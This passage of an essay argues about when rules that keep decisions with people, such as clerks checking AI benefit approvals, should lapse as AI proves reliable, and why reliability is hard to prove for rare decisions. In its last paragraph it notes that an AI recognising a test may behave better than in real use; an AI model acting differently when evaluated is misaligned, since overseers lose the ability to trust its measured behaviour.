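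The opposing view is that rules keeping decisions with people should lapse as AI proves reliable. Moor gave an early version when arguing for the removal of a human override that causes accidents, and Anthropic holds a cautious version, expecting to give AI more autonomy as trust grows. This view has support for decisions with right answers, because a reviewer who was useful when the AI was poor can introduce more errors than they correct once it is good. Keeping the reviewer then requires a reason other than accuracy, such as an applicant's right to have a person answer for the decision.

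A rule that exists because AI makes mistakes should therefore include a condition for ending it. The benefits office could announce that clerks will stop checking approvals if, over 10,000 cases, their changes introduce more errors than they fix. It should also keep auditing and remain able to bring the clerks back, since a new version of the AI may behave differently. Rules that would be justified even if the AI were perfectly accurate, such as those based on legitimacy, need no such condition.

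Reliability is also hard to prove for rare, serious decisions. As with the charity's files, it takes roughly 300 comparable decisions without a failure to be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1%. A company that decides on ten major releases a year would need 30 years to reach that number, and it will have replaced the AI many times by then. Simulated decisions could provide more cases, but an AI that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Human executives don't have a record of 300 flawless releases either, so the case for leaving these decisions to them has to rest on who gave them the authority, who can remove them and who will answer if they are wrong, rather than on proven accuracy.
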